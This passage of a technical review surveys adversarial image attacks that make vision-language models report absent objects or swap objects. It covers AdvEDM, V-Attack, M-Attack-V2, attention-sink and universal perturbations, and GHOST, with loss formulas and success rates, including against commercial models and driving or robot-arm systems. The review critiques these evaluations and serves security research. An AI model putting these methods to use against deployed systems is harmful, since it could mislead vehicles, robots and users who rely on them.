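### Adding or swapping a single object

TokRA's mixtures are accidental, but other attacks deliberately leave most of the scene unchanged, which can do more harm when a model controls a vehicle or robot. *ADVEDM* studied models that make driving decisions or give instructions to a robot arm. When an attack replaces the whole road scene with a plate of fruit, the model reports that no decision is possible and the vehicle does nothing, but adding one pedestrian to an otherwise correct scene makes the model tell the vehicle to brake.

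The insertion version of this attack, AdvEDM-A, starts with a background region and a small reference picture of the new object. Its loss has three parts:

- The first moves the encoder's summary vector for the image towards an equal mixture of the original's and the reference picture's.
- The second moves the features in the chosen region towards those of the reference picture.
- The third keeps the features everywhere else close to the original's, after weighting them by how much attention the encoder pays to each patch.

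AdvEDM-A needs the encoder but not the language model. On 1,000 COCO images at 8/255, five older open models mentioned the added object in 70.2% of their descriptions, and the descriptions kept 71.6% of the other objects. Attacks that match the whole image kept only 11% to 19%. Without the third part of the loss, preservation fell to about 40%. The attack was weak at 4/255, and from 12/255 upwards it began to damage the rest of the scene. (The paper's formula limits the total size of the change, but 8/255 makes sense only as a limit on each pixel value.)

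On two sets of 100 road scenes, the driving decision matched what the added object would call for in 71.5% and 76.3% of cases. For the robot arm, the figure was 64.5%. In one case, the model hallucinated a cup on the table and planned to put a toy figure into it. These attacks alter the image after the camera takes it, so the attacker needs access to the data before it reaches the model.

V-Attack, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, swaps one object for another and needs only two words, such as "dog" and "cat". It relies on a detail of how encoders work. In an attention layer, every patch has a value vector, and the layer's output for each patch is a weighted mixture of the value vectors of all patches. The output for the dog's patch therefore also carries information about the grass and the sky. Nie and colleagues work on the value vectors of the last layer, before that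 layer mixes them. They pick the patches whose value vectors resemble the word "dog", then maximise

Σ [cos(v_i, "cat") − cos(v_i, "dog")]

over those patches and over several open encoders. Unlike the answer-likelihood loss, this one explicitly removes the source as well as adding the target.

Their test gives each answer 1 point if it mentions the target and not the original object, 0 if it mentions the original and not the target, and 0.5 otherwise. At 16/255 on 300 COCO images, the average for captions was 0.504 on LLaVA, 0.536 on InternVL, 0.560 on DeepSeek-VL and 0.668 on GPT-4o. The paper calls this average an attack success rate, but it is not a percentage of successes, since a model that never mentioned either object would score 0.5. The share of answers that earned the full point is at least twice the average, minus one, which is about 34% for GPT-4o and 1% for LLaVA. The true shares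 are probably higher. Three of the six older attacks in the comparison scored below 0.06 on captions of the same images, so answers that mention neither object must be rare when the attack has little effect.

The score also doesn't measure changes to the rest of the picture, so it can't confirm that V-Attack changes only one object. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Replace-then-Perturb*. They find the object with a segmentation model, paint a replacement over it with an image generator, then perturb the original photograph slightly until its patch features match those of the painted version. The model receives only the perturbed photograph. In their main illustration, a stop sign becomes a 50 mph sign.

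The evaluation of Replace-then-Perturb used 1,001 questions about 100 images. About half should have the same answer after the swap, and the rest should have a different one. Asking several questions about an image catches errors that a single question would miss. When an older attack tried to replace the number 31 with a safety helmet, the model reported the helmet but also the head of a person wearing it, although no head was visible. With Replace-then-Perturb, the model answered correctly about the rest of the scene.

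The success rates are hard to interpret because an attacked answer counts as a success if it is at least as similar to the reference answer for the painted picture as to the one for the original. Ties therefore count as successes, and they are likely when both pictures have the same right answer. Jang and colleagues combine five reference models by majority vote and report success rates of 0.457 at 4/255, 0.649 at 8/255 and 0.768 at 16/255 on LLaVA-1.5. But the weakest method in the comparison scored 0.313 at 4/255, so ties and chance perhaps account for 0.3.

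Painting the target also seems to matter less than the paper's title suggests. With the same basic optimiser and a budget of 16/255, the painted target scored 0.625 and a text target 0.607, but the text target did better at the two smaller budgets. Most of the gain came from a second change, a loss that also pushes the features away from those of the original picture. This fits the results for TokRA and V-Attack, where removing the source took deliberate effort.

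### Absent attributes and absent text

There is very little evidence on inserting attributes. The main results for TokRA, AdvEDM and V-Attack all concern whole objects, and *ADVEDM* leaves changes to an object's position or its relations with other objects to future work. An answer-likelihood attack could in principle make a model say that a blue car is red, since VMA could produce chosen sentences about 90% of the time. But that would not show that the model also calls the car red when asked a different question. Testing this would require applying TokRA's approach to a property, by asking the model what colour the car is, whether it is red, and whether it is blue.

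Text that is not in the picture has received slightly more attention, with mostly negative results. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes documents, in a strict black-box setting where the attacker sees only the transcription. Their loss compares two strings through the total length M of their matching blocks:

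ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

The similarity score is 1 for identical strings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An attacker can disrupt a transcription by lowering its similarity to the original, or rewrite a contract or an invoice by raising the transcription's similarity to a chosen text. Without gradients, Sun and colleagues make two versions of the page, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted. They compare the two transcriptions and adjust the page in whichever direction moves the score toward the attacker's goal.

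Some demonstration pages produced repeated or cut-off text, or parts of the prompt, but none of the nine pages completed in the formal pilot reached the threshold for successful disruption (a similarity of 0.05 or less). All attempts to rewrite a page to a chosen text failed. This small pilot tested one attack that had very little information to work with, so it does not show that text insertion is impossible. Liu and Lao's much larger test also almost never produced the exact phrase it targeted.

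Two of the examples suggest that written content can either change or survive. In Jang and colleagues' example, one road sign turns into another, though this is an illustration and not a measured rate. In Zhang and colleagues' potato video, the description still included the watermark from the original film, even though the action changed.

Testers should distinguish these attacks from ones that write real words into the image. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker draws a faint instruction into the picture, within a perturbation budget, and the model reads it. A model that reports this text is not hallucinating, because the text is in the image even if a person overlooks it. Increasing the altered image's contrast before inspecting it would help testers tell the two kinds of attack apart.

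### Transfer to commercial models

The attacks above mostly use the gradients of the target model or its encoder, but attacks on commercial models have to rely on transfer from open encoders. V-Attack was much more successful when the target shared its encoder. Optimised only on LLaVA's encoder, it scored 0.554 on LLaVA's captions, 0.283 on InternVL's and 0.210 on DeepSeek-VL's. Optimising on several encoders at once raised the last two scores to 0.536 and 0.560.

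The most recent results come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They improve an earlier method, M-Attack, which at each step takes a random crop of the altered image and a random crop of the target image and makes their features more similar. They found that two largely overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients. The likely reason is that the encoders cut pictures along a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes the content of every patch. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ̄ the average correlation between the crops' random parts, the variance of the average is at most

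σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄σ²

The first term shrinks as K grows, and about ten crops gave most of the benefit. M-Attack-V2 also uses a few pictures similar to the target, which give the optimisation a steadier goal than random crops of one picture.

The success rate rose from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models released in 2026 are still vulnerable to targeted images made without access to the models.

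These rates probably include attacks that did not completely replace the original object. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that follows M-Attack's. The commercial model describes both the altered image and the target image, a language model rates how similar the descriptions are, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. This rule does not test whether the model still recognizes the original object. By this measure, the paper's own attack succeeded on GPT-4o 61.7% of the time, although the average similarity was only 0.27. At least one of three keywords for the target appeared in 52.0% of the descriptions, and all three appeared in 9.9%.

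Lu and colleagues' attack uses 20 pictures to compute one perturbation at 16/255 for each target. The attacker can then add that perturbation to any other picture without running a new optimisation. The 61.7% success rate was measured on pictures that were not used in the optimisation. The rate was 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. M-Attack's perturbations, each made for a particular picture, worked on GPT-4o only 3.4% of the time when added to other pictures.

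Evidence on inserting a single object into commercial models' answers is older. V-Attack scored 0.534 on GPT-5's captions and 0.405 on its answers to questions. The corresponding scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.441 and 0.443. Reasoning did not protect OpenAI's o3, where the attack scored 0.589 on captions. ADVEDM tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 on 100 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It reports that insertion succeeded about 30 percentage points less often than on open models, which implies a rate near 40%. Visible edits such as GHOST's can also transfer.

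Results for one version of a model are a poor guide to results for the next. Claude 4 was the most resistant model in Nie and colleagues' test, scoring 0.263 on captions, and Lu and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded on Claude only 14.5% of the time, even with pictures M-Attack had optimised. Zhao and colleagues report an 85% success rate for the same attack on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the increase.

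## How attacks use a model's existing tendency to hallucinate

An attacker who only wants to make a model less reliable doesn't have to choose a false object in advance. Vision-language models already report objects that aren't there in ordinary photographs, so it may be enough to make them do it more often. Testers then have no target word to search for, and the errors look like ones the model makes without an attack. Such attacks also raise the question of whether induced hallucinations in general occur because the altered image makes the model guess from its language prior or because it supplies false visual evidence.

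### Two-part answers and attention sinks

*Mirage in the Eyes*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, starts with the data used to train models to answer questions about images. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and several other open models were trained on LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a collection of example answers that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions. The answers tend to describe the scene first, then move on to summaries, minor details or loosely related facts. One describes zebras living in a zoo, then adds that zoos educate visitors and contribute to conservation.

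The study measured this drift with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a sentence. Scores fell after the first few sentences, both in the training answers and in the models' own descriptions. According to the study, this happens because models copy the two-part pattern, and training on the second part teaches them to write details they cannot see.

The drop often coincides with an attention sink. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight and draws information from them in proportion. A sink gets a high weight from nearly every later token, so it appears as a vertical stripe on a map of these weights. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of the sinks were punctuation, articles and other tokens with little meaning. Sentences after a sink had lower CLIPScores than sentences before it.

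The internal vectors of sink tokens were also closer to the average vector of the image and prompt than those of other tokens were. *Mirage in the Eyes* therefore suggests that a sink holds a rough summary of the input, which later tokens use instead of the image. A single vector can't hold everything in a scene, so the model fills in what is missing.

This evidence is only correlational. Having little left to describe in the image might cause both the sink and the weaker sentences. A low CLIPScore also does not necessarily indicate a hallucination, since a sentence about a park's lively atmosphere may be true even if it matches the image poorly.

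### An attack without a target

The attack tries to create sinks deliberately. It needs white-box access to a model, and repeats four steps:

1. The model describes the current version of the image.
2. The attacker compares the internal vector of each generated token with h̄, the average vector of the image and prompt tokens. The token with the highest cosine similarity becomes the candidate sink, s.
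3. Two losses measure how far s is from behaving like a sink.
4. The attacker changes the image slightly to lower those losses, staying within the perturbation budget.

The attention loss makes later tokens attend to the candidate. If a(j, s) is the weight that token j gives to s, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

L_attn = −Σ log a(j, s), summed over s and all the tokens after it.

The embedding loss makes the candidate's own vector, h_s, more like the average of the input:

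L_emb = max(0, σ − cos(h_s, h̄))

The similarity term of the loss falls to zero once the similarity reaches σ, a threshold based on the sinks that occur naturally in that model. The attack uses this threshold because the attacker wants an incomplete summary, not an accurate one. The attack minimises L_attn + αL_emb, where α balances the two terms.

Neither loss contains an object or a false sentence, and the candidate can change between rounds. In a run on a photograph of a man eating cereal, the candidate changed from "items" to "is", then to "hand", then to a full stop. By that point LLaVA-1.5 was describing a woman with a box of cereal.

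This example doesn't fit the explanation very well. The word "woman" appears before the first full stop, so the final sink could not have caused that error. A perturbation optimised to redirect attention also changes the visual tokens, which may account for some of its effect. In another experiment, the researchers cut answers off before a sink appeared, and the attack still raised InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words from 52.56% to 69.99%. The paper includes attention maps for individual examples but no count of how many more sinks the attack produces.

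### How much hallucination the attack adds

The main test used photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed human annotations. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucinated sentences rose from 59.62% to 65.07%, or about one extra hallucinated sentence for every four images. The share rose by 6.46 points on MiniGPT-4, 3.88 on InstructBLIP and 3.36 on Shikra.

These effects are much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure. LLaVA-1.5's share of hallucinated words was 75.74% at 5/255, compared with 71.68% on the original images. Its descriptions also became shorter, so the average number of hallucinated words per image fell from 79 to 75.

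The method of choosing output tokens affected the hallucination rate more than the attack did. The figures above come from beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel. With greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 45.17% of sentences on the original images, over 14 points lower than with beam search. Images optimised on LLaVA-1.5 itself raised the rate by at most 7.87 points under any decoding method.

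Two human experts checked some of GPT-4's judgements and also found more hallucination under attack. Based on their labels, the 7.87-point increase on LLaVA-1.5 was 5.14 points, and a 2.96-point increase on MiniGPT-4 was 2.78 points. GPT-4 may therefore have overstated the effect on LLaVA-1.5.

Random Gaussian noise sometimes increased hallucination more than the attack did. On MiniGPT-4 at 2/255 with beam search, noise added 5.22 points and the attack added 3.29. Noise also added slightly more on MiniGPT-4 at 5/255 (2.98 against 2.89) and on Shikra at 2/255 (3.12 against 3.09). This is hard to see in the paper's comparison tables, which compare the noise result at each budget with the attack's best result at any budget.

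These three cases are exceptions, however. The paper has results for four models, three budgets and three decoding methods (the third, nucleus sampling, picks at random among the likeliest tokens), which makes 36 comparisons. The attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences in all 36 and did better than noise in 33. Averaging the 12 results at each budget gives the following changes, in percentage points:

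| Budget | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| 5/255 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | +6.2 | −1.4 |

The attack's effect grows with the budget but the effect of noise does not, which is good evidence that the attack does more than add noise.

*Mirage in the Eyes* reports neither the number of images nor any error bars, but its noise results allow a rough estimate of chance variation. If noise has little real effect, the spread of the 36 changes under noise mostly reflects chance, and their standard deviation is about 2.2 points. The difference between two independent sets of about 1,000 sentences each (roughly 200 images) would vary by about that much. This sample size is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because sentences about the same image are related and the noisy and original images produce similar answers. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, a single change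 of 2 or 3 points, including MiniGPT-4's 3.29, could easily be chance. LLaVA-1.5's change of 5.45 points at 8/255 is about two and a half standard deviations, so it is less likely to be chance.

The study also measured accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Each answer scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/3 of a percentage point, which implies a test of 100 questions. Attacks at 8/255 lowered the accuracy of the models they were optimised on by 2 to 7.67 points. These drops are weak evidence because the standard error of a single accuracy score on 100 questions is about 5 points. Accuracy rose by up to 3 points under some attacks. The paper attributes this to the human answer labels, but sampling error is a simpler explanation. A wrong answer to an OK-VQA question also isn't necessarily a hallucination.

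### Transfer between models

Images optimised on one model often raised hallucination in the others. The largest increase in the beam-search results was on Shikra, whose share of hallucinated sentences rose by 10.90 points with images made against LLaVA-1.5. Images made against Shikra itself added at most 4.93 points. Attacks don't normally work better on a model they weren't optimised for, so chance may explain some of that gap.

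Across all the transfer results, the average increase was 6.8 points when the two models used the same type of image encoder and 3.0 points when they did not. The four language models were similar, since all are versions of LLaMA or its derivative Vicuna. The difference between the two averages therefore suggests that much of the effect starts in the visual features. If the attack worked only by exploiting how these language models distribute attention, the encoder should have mattered less.

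The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 points for GPT-4o mini and 5.32 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two commercial models tested, both of which are now old. The paper reports no noise control for either, and noise alone raised InstructBLIP's share by 5.29 points in one of the open-model tests. The increases are too small to show that the attack works on commercial systems. There is stronger evidence that it works on open models with hallucination reduction.

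### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can also disturb the visual features directly, without computing anything from the language model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, compute one perturbation that can be added to any image. Their method, VEV-UAP, previously had the name Doubly-UAP. It has no target and no text. It finds the perturbation δ that maximises

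the average of 1 − cos(E_c(x), E_c(x + δ))

over a set of training images x, where E_c is the output of a chosen component c inside the encoder. The attacker only wants that output to differ from the original, and has no preference about what replaces it.

The effect of an attack depends heavily on which component it targets. V-Attack targets value vectors, but an attention layer also has query and key vectors, which decide how much each patch draws on the others. Kim and colleagues attacked each type of vector, and the attention weights themselves, in early, middle, late or all layers. They then measured how similar the language model's final internal state remained, with 1 meaning no change in direction. On a classification task with LLaVA-1.5, attacking the middle-layer value vectors reduced the similarity to 0.41, while the next most effective target, the middle-layer attention weights,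 reduced it only to 0.757.

Attacking the middle-layer value vectors succeeded in 93.6% of classification cases on LLaVA-1.5, 93.7% on InstructBLIP and 96.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. Attacking the value vectors in all layers at once succeeded in 21.8%, 40.5% and 88.9%. Kim and colleagues think the robust layers dilute the attack, since a single perturbation has to act on all of them.

These rates measure disruption of a classification task. A disrupted model might name an absent object, give a vague answer or fail to recognise what is there, so they don't measure how often attacks induce hallucination. But they show that an attacker can change what the language model receives on almost any image, without knowing the question or the language model.

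### Hiding one object can make a model invent another

Guesmi and Shafique argue that when an attack hides an object by suppressing the features of its region, it leaves a "semantic gap" that the language model fills with something plausible. They argue that the model is less likely to invent an object if the attack instead makes the region's features look like background, because this leaves no gap to fill.

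Their own attack, background-consistent re-encoding, follows this idea. The attacker has white-box access and draws a box around the object to hide. Let r be a visual token inside the box and b a token outside it. In each of several late encoder layers, the attack minimises three losses:

- **Statistical alignment:** ‖μ_r − μ_b‖² + ‖σ_r − σ_b‖², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the features inside and outside the box. This makes the two sets of features similar overall.
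- **Background projection:** the average of ‖r − r̂‖², where r̂ is a weighted mixture of background tokens, with the most similar tokens weighted most heavily. This makes each token in the box resemble actual background content.
- **Background preservation:** the average of ‖b′ − b‖², where b′ is the background token after the attack. This protects the rest of the scene.

A fourth term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The perturbation budget is 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals 51/255, over three times the 16/255 common in other attacks.

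Guesmi and Shafique tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and an unstated number from COCO. They compared it with simply masking the region, with PRM, which disrupts features across the whole image, and with VIP, which suppresses attention and value vectors from the region. In each cell below, the first number is the share of images in which the object disappeared from the caption, and the second is the grounded hallucination rate, which counts new objects that a detector cannot find.

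| Images and model | Masking | PRM | VIP | Re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, InstructBLIP | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.19 |
| ImageNet, BLIP-2 | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.95 / 0.17 |
| ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.14 |
| COCO, InstructBLIP | 1.00 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.23 |
| COCO, BLIP-2 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.21 |
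| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.18 |

Re-encoding hid the object about as often as VIP did, or more often, but VIP's rate of grounded hallucination was 2.3 to 3.4 times as high. The 3.4 comes from LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, where VIP's rate was 0.48. This is the only rate that differs from the share of original objects lost from the caption. If the two were equal, the ratio would be 2.7.

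The match in all the other results is a bigger problem. If the reported hallucination rates only measure lost objects, the table shows that re-encoding damages the description less, not that models invent fewer objects. Other figures in the paper don't settle this. The ablation's best version, apparently the full method, has a hallucination rate of 0.08 on InstructBLIP, but the main table gives 0.19 and 0.23 for the same model.

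Even if the rates are right, semantic gaps may not explain the difference. Re-encoding includes a loss term that protects the background, so it could cause fewer errors by damaging less of the image. VIP also distorts the image more. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, VIP's images scored 0.65 to 0.80 and the re-encoded ones scored 0.94 to 0.96. A fairer test would add the background-preservation loss to a suppression attack and match the two attacks for visible distortion.

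Re-encoding does not eliminate hallucination either. When Guesmi and Shafique applied it to early, middle and late layers of InstructBLIP's encoder, it hid the object in 22%, 41% and 91% of cases, with hallucination rates of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.18. The caption of their results table says that late layers give lower hallucination, but the reported rates increase from early to late layers. Comparisons of hiding attacks therefore need to hold the hiding success rate constant, because an attack that rarely hides anything will cause little hallucination.

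Two of the paper's examples suggest different origins for the invented content. In an underwater scene, re-encoding made InstructBLIP replace the hidden object with a sea urchin. The paper describes this as a substitution that fits the reef, but if there was no sea urchin, it is an insertion error that a language prior would make more likely. VIP made the model describe the same picture as fireworks. A coral reef doesn't make fireworks a likely guess, so the distorted image features probably resembled those of fireworks.

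### Through language priors or around them?

The reef examples illustrate two ways in which an attack could work. It could weaken the visual evidence until the model falls back on its language prior, or it could create false evidence that overrides the prior. A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose the model's inclination to say that an object is present is

s = p + w · e

where p is how much it expects the object in such a scene, e is the visual evidence for or against the object, and w is the weight it gives that evidence. It answers yes if s is above zero. Real models are not this simple, but the equation helps to separate the predictions.

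An attack that exploits the prior reduces w, so that s approaches p as w approaches zero. On a photograph of an empty beach, the model may start to report a surfboard, for which p is positive, but it will never report a photocopier, for which p is negative, however large the attack budget. An attack that does not rely on the prior increases e instead. With a large enough budget, it can make the model report either object, but the surfboard needs a smaller increase in e because its s starts closer to the level at which the model answers yes.

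Both explanations therefore predict that plausible objects are easier to induce. Researchers could distinguish them by testing whether attacks on implausible objects stop improving as the budget grows.

The closest experiment, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017), is much older than current models. It attacked MCB and N2NMN, two systems that answered questions about images by choosing from a fixed list of common answers. The attack's loss function rewarded the target answer and penalised whatever other answer the system currently preferred. The experiment used five images and 6,000 pairs of questions and target answers from a standard dataset, and the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on both systems.

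They then chose answers of the wrong type, such as a colour for a question that begins "How many". The attack's success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. They also failed to make MCB answer "partly" when asked what animal was next to a man. After the attack, MCB's top answer, "yes", had a probability of only 4.2%, and "partly" was not among its five most likely answers.

This looks like the upper limit that the language-prior explanation predicts, but the prior concerns the wording rather than the scene. The 6,000 ordinary questions were often unrelated to the five pictures, yet the attacks still succeeded. When Xu, Chen and colleagues tried ten question-and-answer pairs on 5,000 images, nine pairs worked on every image and one, which was different for each system, worked on none. Success depended almost entirely on whether the answer suited the question.

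In N2NMN and MCB, expectations about language prevented attacks from inducing some answers, but expectations about the scene gave little protection. Yes and no both fit a question such as "Is there a photocopier in the image?", so expectations about language would not stop an attacker from inducing a false yes.

The barrier may also be lower in current models, which write freely instead of choosing from a list. VMA usually made open models produce its target sentences. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the models and attacks differ and the VMA test did not vary how well the target sentence suited the question.

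Recent work on unaltered images supports a real but limited role for language priors. Fang and colleagues, who asked models to complete sentences about pictures, measured the strength of the prior as

P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

with both probabilities taken from the model before it received the image. A stronger prior went with more errors in all five models tested. The effect was small, though, once a model had passed every check of what it could see. Among those cases, a prior of at least 0.99 lowered final accuracy by 1.8 to 7.8 points, and four of the five comparisons involved only about 140 to 220 cases. Fang and colleagues also say that this bias is harder to observe in stronger models. An attack that depended on it should therefore work less well on newer models, yet targeted transfer attacks still succeed on most images with some commercial models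 released in 2026.

*Beyond Language Priors* argues that object hallucination has a visual origin. The study mapped which parts of the image influenced LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers. The map was more concentrated, with 6.2% lower entropy, when the model wrongly reported an absent object than when it correctly said no. The model seemed to be responding to a particular part of the image that it had mistaken for the object, since guessing from the scene might have spread the influence more widely. However, a map computed for a particular answer may partly reflect that answer, so this doesn't prove that a misread region caused the error.

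The same paper's attack, which flips yes/no answers, is also weaker evidence of fragile visual features than it first appears. The attack uses a loss that rewards the false answer and gradients through the whole model, so the perturbation could work either by making the features resemble the object or by exploiting how the language model turns features into a yes.

Attacks with a chosen target probably mostly bypass the scene prior, since they can replace a picture's content with that of an unrelated image. The language model may still contribute by merging old and new content (semantic fusion). The prior can have more influence when an attack has no target. In the examples from *Mirage in the Eyes*, the attacks added a person beside a clock tower, more people near a surfer, and bread and carrots to a bowl of bananas. These additions all suit their scenes, but the examples are few and selected,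 and the paper does not measure how plausible the added objects are across its test images.

None of these studies varies the plausibility of the false object while holding the image and the attack constant. POPE's questions would suit such a test, because its random and adversarial versions ask about unlikely and likely absent objects in the same photographs. A tester could apply one attack to both kinds of object, raise the attack budget in steps, and record the probability of a "yes" at each step. The model would have to recognise the objects equally well when they are present, and the objects should resemble the picture's contents to a similar degree. Otherwise, in a picture of bananas, a knife might be easier to induce than a giraffe only because a banana stem looks a bit like a blade.

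If the false-yes rate for unlikely objects levels off while the rate for likely ones keeps rising, the attack works largely through the prior. The attack can override the prior if both rates approach 100%. The test should attack only the encoder, because an attack that rewards the word "yes" could raise both rates without making the model falsely detect the objects. It should also include the usual control questions about other absent objects.

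In a second test, a tester could add the same universal perturbation to photographs of beaches, kitchens and streets and compare the objects the model invents. If it invents surfboards on the beaches and ovens in the kitchens, that would point to the language prior. If it invents the same object in all three places, that would mean the perturbation itself supplies the false evidence.

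## Natural-looking edits that make models see absent objects

Most of the attacks in the last two sections limit how much each pixel value can change. GHOST, which reshaped a banana's stem until models reported a knife, has no such limit, but people who look at the edited picture must still judge that it contains no knife.

Visible edits resemble ordinary inputs, since real photographs also contain stems that look like blades. But they make it harder to check that the object is absent, because a reshaped stem could be anything between a stem and a knife.

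### How GHOST edits an image

Yazdan Parast and colleagues, who presented GHOST at the ICLR conference in 2026, don't optimise the pixels. They change the photograph's CLIP embedding, a single vector that summarises its content, and have an image generator draw a picture to match. The generator is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. The method has four stages:

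1. **Mapping.** The attacked model has its own encoder and expects many visual tokens, not one CLIP vector. A small neural network, the mapper, learns to predict those tokens from the CLIP embedding. The gradient can then pass from the model's answer to the embedding without going through the image generator, which would be slow.
2. **Optimisation.** The embedding changes until the model, reading the mapped tokens, gives "yes" a high enough probability.
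3. **Generation.** The diffusion model draws the new picture. It starts from a partly noised copy of the original instead of pure noise, which preserves most of the layout.
4. **Filtering.** An object detector called OWLv2 searches the picture for the target. If it finds one, GHOST discards the picture.

The optimisation minimises a loss with three parts. With c for the embedding, c₀ for its original value, q for the question and m for the mapper, the loss is

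L(c) = −log p("yes" | q, m(c)) + λ₁ · cos(c, t) + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖²

The first part rewards a yes answer, and the question's wording varies from step to step so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. In the second part, t is the CLIP embedding of phrases such as "a photo of a knife". Penalising similarity to t discourages the generator from drawing a knife. The third part keeps the embedding close to the original. The first two parts conflict by design, because the embedding has to resemble a knife to the attacked model but not to CLIP.

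The mapper only approximates what the model will receive. When GPT-4 rated the models' descriptions, those written from mapped tokens scored 76.0% as high as those written from real images for Qwen2.5-VL, and 54.5% as high for LLaVA-v1.6. GHOST therefore tests the finished image on the model itself, and counts a success only if the model answers yes and the detector finds no target.

### How often it works

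The main test used ten COCO object classes. For each class, Yazdan Parast and colleagues searched the photographs that did not contain the object and took the 1,000 whose CLIP embeddings were closest to that of the object's name. They then dropped those for which the model already answered yes when asked whether the object was present.

| Model | Photographs | Successes | Success rate | People's "yes" votes |
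|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% | not tested |

These rates are per photograph, and each photograph got several attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST generated 31,081 pictures, of which about 9% were successes. The detector rejected another 2,737, nearly as many as succeeded. For toilets, it rejected 817 and left only 289 successes. The penalty on object similarity evidently doesn't stop the generator from drawing the target, so the success rate depends heavily on the filter.

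The success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was lower with a stricter filter. When any of four detectors could reject a picture, the rate was 22.7% for five of the classes. The main test used OWLv2 alone, and its counts for the same classes give 31.8%. Nearly three in ten of the original successes might therefore fail the stricter check, although the two tests used different numbers of photographs.

The results extend beyond COCO to ObjectNet, another collection of photographs, where the rate for ten other objects was 28%. They also extend to photographs chosen at random instead of for how well they suit the object. The rate there was 39% across four classes, but only after Yazdan Parast and colleagues lowered the required probability of "yes" and let the generator change more of the picture. That fits the idea that a less plausible object needs stronger visual evidence, though they changed too many things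 at once to test it.

The experiment had no control that ran the generator without the optimisation. The generator redraws the whole picture, and redrawing alone might flip some answers, especially with four attempts. There is some indirect evidence that the optimisation matters. Pictures were more likely to fool the model when the optimisation had to reach a higher probability of "yes" first.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tried five attributes and relations, such as whether a vase is transparent or a boat is near the shore. Success rates ranged from 15% to 55% and averaged 32.2%. This adds little to the thin evidence on attributes, because they used no detector for these questions and the human study didn't cover them. An edit may have actually made the vase transparent, in which case the model's answer was correct.

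### What the 11% means

Forty people looked at samples of the successful pictures and answered whether the object was there. The models had answered yes to every one of these pictures, but people said no in 89% of votes on the LLaVA pictures and 86.3% of votes on the Qwen pictures.

The remaining votes are harder to interpret because the percentages are shares of votes, not of pictures. The LLaVA sample had about 500 pictures and 1,590 votes, roughly three per picture, and about 175 votes were yes. If all the yes votes were for pictures on which every viewer agreed, about 11% of the pictures look like they contain the object. If each yes vote was for a different picture, at least one viewer saw the object in about 35% of the pictures. For the Qwen sample, the range is 14% to 44%.

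The procedure from *RePOPE*, which drops questions with debatable answers, would remove a share within those ranges, lowering the success rate to 18–25% on LLaVA-v1.6 and 17–26% on Qwen2.5-VL. Those rates are still high for images that the models originally answered correctly.

Some of the yes votes may be mistakes. To check the voters, the study mixed in pictures that did contain the object, and people missed it in 8.8% of votes. It didn't include ordinary pictures without the object, so it can't estimate how often people say yes when nothing in the picture is misleading. Anyone repeating the study should add such pictures.

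Even voters who made no mistakes would disagree about some of these pictures, because GHOST searches for images that resemble the absent object. As the stem becomes more like a blade, the model starts to answer yes before people do, and GHOST finds pictures between those two points. Because the pictures are generated, there was no real stem or knife in front of a camera to settle the question, and the only standard for what a picture contains is what people see in it.

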